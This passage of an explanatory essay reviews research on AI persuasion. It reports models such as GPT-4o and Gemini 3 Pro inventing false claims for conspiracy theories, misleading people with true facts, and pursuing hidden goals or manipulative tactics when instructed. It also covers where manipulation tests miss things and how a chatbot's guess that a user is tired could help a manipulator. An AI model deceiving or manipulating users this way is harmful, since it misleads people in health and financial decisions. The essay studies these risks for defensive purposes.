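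The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale and the share of the model's checkable claims for the theory that a separate AI fact-checker rated false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

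The fact-checker classed 91 percent of the theories as false, yet without the accuracy instruction the model promoted them about as effectively as it refuted them. The standard safeguards made little difference, since the model tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of conversations with or without them. The accuracy instruction cut the promotional effect by about 60 percent and left the refutations about as effective as before. The groups were recruited separately, and people in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

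The instruction reduced the model's persuasive effect in two ways. In 14.8 percent of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it, so belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. In the rest, it argued for the theory but had only 64 percent of the standard version's effect. Costello and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to the first of these, but their figures suggest a more even split. If the model had always argued for the theory, its effect would have been about 7.6 points (64 percent of 11.9), so weaker arguments account for somewhat more than half of the fall from 11.9 to 4.6.

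In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked with one of four leading models of the time, which again had permission to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16.1 to 23.2 points, and between 41 and 89 percent of their claims for it were false. Under the same instructions, GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.0 points. It argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of these conversations and refused in 15.6 percent. Resistance built into the model is better protection than an accuracy instruction, because a campaign that writes its own instructions can leave out the one about accuracy.

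The results also strengthen the case for safeguards that don't rely on users. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84), and their trust in AI rose more after it misled them, even though they had passed attention checks and described a theory in their own words. Nobody has tested the accuracy instruction on people who skim, but it should still help them, mainly because the model would make fewer false claims that could mislead them.

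However, a model can leave out only the falsehoods it can detect. Even when the model was arguing against a conspiracy theory and had the accuracy instruction, 4.0 percent of its claims were false, or roughly one false claim in every two conversations, since each had about 12 checkable claims. The answer about the supplement was an ordinary mistake, and telling the model to be truthful might not have prevented it.

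### Misleading people with true facts

GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories somewhat when it had to be accurate. With the standard version, belief rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, about the same as the overall average. Costello and colleagues attribute this to "paltering", or using true statements to create a false impression. A model can do this by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or putting two true claims side by side so that they seem connected.

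A chatbot could truthfully tell the sleepless user that a trial found the supplement safe, without mentioning that the trial excluded everyone on prescription drugs. A truthfulness rule then depends again on the user to notice the problem, which is hard even for alert readers because no sentence is false.

In Jones and colleagues' reasoning-question experiments, the odds that an AI changed someone's mind were about 1.5 times as high when it paltered, meaning that it made misleading statements that were technically true. This correlation is weak evidence about the effect of paltering alone, because the models almost always made false statements in the same conversations. Paltering was also hard to identify. Two of the researchers coded the same conversations and agreed only modestly about which statements were misleading (a kappa of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A developer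 would need more reliable labels than that to train a model not to palter.

One alternative is to require that the whole answer leave an accurate impression and include the fact most likely to change the user's decision. This is harder to check than individual claims, because a fact-checker can verify sentences one by one but has to know the subject to see what is missing.

### Testing for manipulation before release

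Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their views before and after receiving one-sided information. A comparison group turned over cards with written arguments. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards one of two investment funds. The researchers told the model not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation in one version, and to use specific manipulative tactics in the other.

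The table shows the percentage of people who switched sides after receiving information that opposed their initial position. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Subject | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, both versions of the AI changed significantly more minds than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. In health, only the AI with manipulative instructions beat the cards, which were unusually effective there, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from other users. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health, which may reflect its safety training.

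The researchers also measured actions. In finance, about 60 percent of those who talked to either AI staked some of a bonus payment on their chosen investment, compared with 52 percent of those who read cards. In health, participants could give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement they preferred. About one in ten did so in each group, so the AI's influence on opinions did not clearly extend to purchases.

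The researchers had another AI check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of the model's responses when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it had only a hidden goal, yet the two versions changed minds at nearly the same rate.

One reason is that only some of the cues were associated with successful persuasion. People were less likely to adopt the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. Fear and guilt may have put people off, or the model may have used them when people were already resisting. Both versions could also present facts and arguments, which probably accounted for much of the persuasion.

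Measurement error could also hide a real link. The AI judge was 95 percent accurate on clear examples but only 57 percent accurate, measured against human ratings, on deliberately difficult ones. The researchers also counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unknown how many more cues the model used in health, where instructions to manipulate made the most difference to the outcome. It is therefore safest not to infer that a model is harmless from a low cue count or effective from a high one.

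### Who and what the test misses

The eight cues were guilt, fear, false urgency, false promises, pressure to conform, disparaging a group, doubt about one's surroundings and doubt about one's own perception. They did not include confidence, fluency, length or the number of facts. The six confident paragraphs about the supplement would probably contain none of the eight and not be flagged. Flattery is also missing, although Jones and colleagues linked it to success more consistently than any other tactic.

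This is defensible in a test for manipulation, since a long or confident answer may be honest. But a developer who used the test to measure undue influence in general would miss the features that seem most likely to sway someone who is not thinking hard.

The participants were also more engaged than many users. They had to exchange at least five messages with the model or read all six cards on a policy. They answered questions about their attitudes to AI, skill with it, financial knowledge and interest in health, and those in the finance studies took a quiz on the investment rules. Akbulut and colleagues report no measure of attention, effort or tiredness, so their results don't allow a comparison between careful and careless participants.

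People who skim might be harder to influence because they would leave before the fifth message or miss most of the arguments, which would narrow the AI's advantage over the cards. Appeals to fear and urgency, however, could work better on them than on the people in these studies. A line such as "only two left at this price" takes a second to read, and a person who is not weighing it may not notice that it is exaggerated. Both possibilities are guesses, but results for participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons, which is a reason not to assume that results from attentive people carry over to tired ones.

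The researchers also generated conversations with four types of simulated users, who varied in expertise and in how much they resisted. All four had instructions to take an interest in the arguments and reason them through. It would be easy to add a fifth type that replied "ok" and asked nothing. This could show whether the model pushes harder when users don't resist, though not how a tired person reacts.

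Adding user types to a test would not settle which tasks to include. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios, including a debate, a negotiation and a sales conversation. When the models were ranked by how often they manipulated in each of five tasks, the rankings were almost unrelated (an average correlation of 0.055). Models that manipulated more in the debate tended to manipulate less in the sales task. With only six models, each correlation is imprecise, and the models' targets were other AI systems or a scripted buyer rather than people. Product quality affected manipulation most in the sales task, so a model that describes a good supplement honestly in a test may not be honest about a bad one.

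### Matching the wording to the evidence

People take confidence as a sign of accuracy, so a model that sounds equally sure of everything misleads them. If it sounded sure only when it was likely to be right, the same habit would protect them. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 percent of the statements it makes with 80 percent confidence are true.

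In an invented example, a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and states them all firmly. A reader who judges by tone accepts all 20 errors. If the chatbot instead states 60 answers firmly, 3 of them wrong, and hedges the other 40, 17 of them wrong, a reader who accepts the firm answers and holds off on the rest accepts only 3 errors. This reader avoids the other 17 without examining any evidence, but also delays accepting 23 correct answers. Hedging 40 answers at random would leave about 12 errors among the firm ones, so the benefit depends on hedging the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

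Models can indicate how likely their answers are to be right, to some extent, when they give their confidence as a number. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average the models were 88 percent confident and 79 percent accurate. They were most overconfident on hard questions. When they guessed a person's age at death, they put their chances of being within one year at 34.2 percent, but the true figure was 9.6 percent. They were too cautious about being within 20 years, putting their chances at 80.5 percent when the true figure was 92.0 percent.

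Models that reason before answering did much better on this task. The correlation between their stated confidence and their true chance of being right averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be better. But chatbots rarely give users a percentage, and a percentage may not mean much to someone who is very tired.

Words are a less reliable sign of a model's confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the other answers contradicted it. If 3 out of 10 did, its confidence was 70 percent. They then averaged the model's confidence over every sentence containing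 a given phrase, such as "I think", to find out how much confidence the phrase conveyed when that model used it.

The meanings of the models' confidence phrases shifted with the subject. For GPT-5, the average gap between a phrase's usual meaning and the model's confidence in a particular sentence was 11 percentage points within one set of questions, but 26 points when the researchers applied the meaning from one set to another. The gaps were smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 8 and 12 points, perhaps partly because it used different phrases for nearly the same level of confidence. A user who learned what "probably" meant in answers about history could therefore be misled by it in answers about medicines.

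Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly consistent order. Much of that consistency came from the contrast between sentences with and without a hedge, and it disappeared when Liu and Cohan compared only the hedges. This suggests that models signal "sure" and "unsure" better than they signal degrees of doubt. That may be enough for a tired reader, who would probably miss the difference between "likely" and "quite likely" anyway. But the researchers had told the models to hedge when uncertain. Without that instruction, models may not hedge, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research finding that they tend to prioritize decisiveness over expressing uncertainty.

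Developers can train models to hedge in a way that better matches their confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that estimates the model's confidence in each claim and rewrites the answer to include phrases that match it. The model then learns from the rewritten answers, which make the same claims as the originals. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that instead corrects the wording after the model has answered. The paper reports substantial improvements but describes the calibration of wording as "largely unsolved".

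Faithful hedging cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If all ten answers repeat the same error about a drug interaction, counting contradictions gives the model full confidence in it, and the training would teach the model to sound certain. Placement also matters, because the sleepless user read only one paragraph and would have missed a perfectly calibrated "may" in the fifth. The opening sentence should state any doubt about the point most important to the decision.

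### Adapting to a tired user

A chatbot could also try to detect when someone is tired and change how it responds. It might give a shorter answer, put the caution first, or suggest leaving a big decision until the morning. No published experiment appears to have tested this, so the case for it rests on older research and on what such a system would have to do.

Shorter answers would help people take in more of the message, including any caution, but McGuire's account of persuasion implies that they would also help people take in a false claim. Shortening therefore helps only if the answer is accurate and the model cuts background detail while keeping the warning about prescription drugs.

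An overnight delay is easier to justify for purchases, but it could be dangerous for someone who asks about chest pain at 3 a.m. and insulting to a night-shift worker who is normally awake then.

The system would also make mistakes about who is tired. Suppose 30 out of 100 people using a chatbot at midnight are too tired to read carefully, and software can spot 80 percent of them from their typing and the time, but wrongly flags 20 percent of the others. It would flag 24 tired people and 14 alert ones, and miss 6 tired people. More than a third of the people flagged would be alert. Giving them a short answer with a button for more detail would do little harm, but withholding the answer would be hard to justify.

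Better detection would require more data, such as a user's typing speed, usual bedtime or readings from a sleep tracker. Together, these form a record of the user's health and habits, which a company could leak, sell or be forced to hand over to a court. Software could avoid some of these risks by estimating the user's state on their own phone and deleting the estimate after the conversation.

A manipulator could still use the estimate. The flag that prompts one chatbot to postpone a purchase could prompt another to make its sales pitch. Mistakes would also matter less in manipulation than in protection, because a manipulator loses little by pitching to an alert person, while a protective system would annoy that person by stepping in.

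Costello and colleagues' results suggest how much it could help a persuader to know whom to target. They used participants' characteristics to estimate the difference in belief between people who heard an AI argue for a conspiracy theory and people who heard it argue against it. The difference was 17.5 points among the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 among the most persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, and frequent users were harder. The researchers looked at lasting differences between people and did not measure temporary states such as tiredness. But a company that can tell who trusts its chatbot may have a good idea of whom it could influence most.

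A chatbot can provide much of the benefit without detecting whether a user is tired or distracted. It could put the most important caution first for everyone, and let people turn on a setting, while rested, that holds certain purchases until the next day. It could also choose warnings based on the question instead of the user's state. Recognising that someone is asking about a prescription drug is much easier than recognising that they are exhausted, and alert people need to know about drug interactions too.
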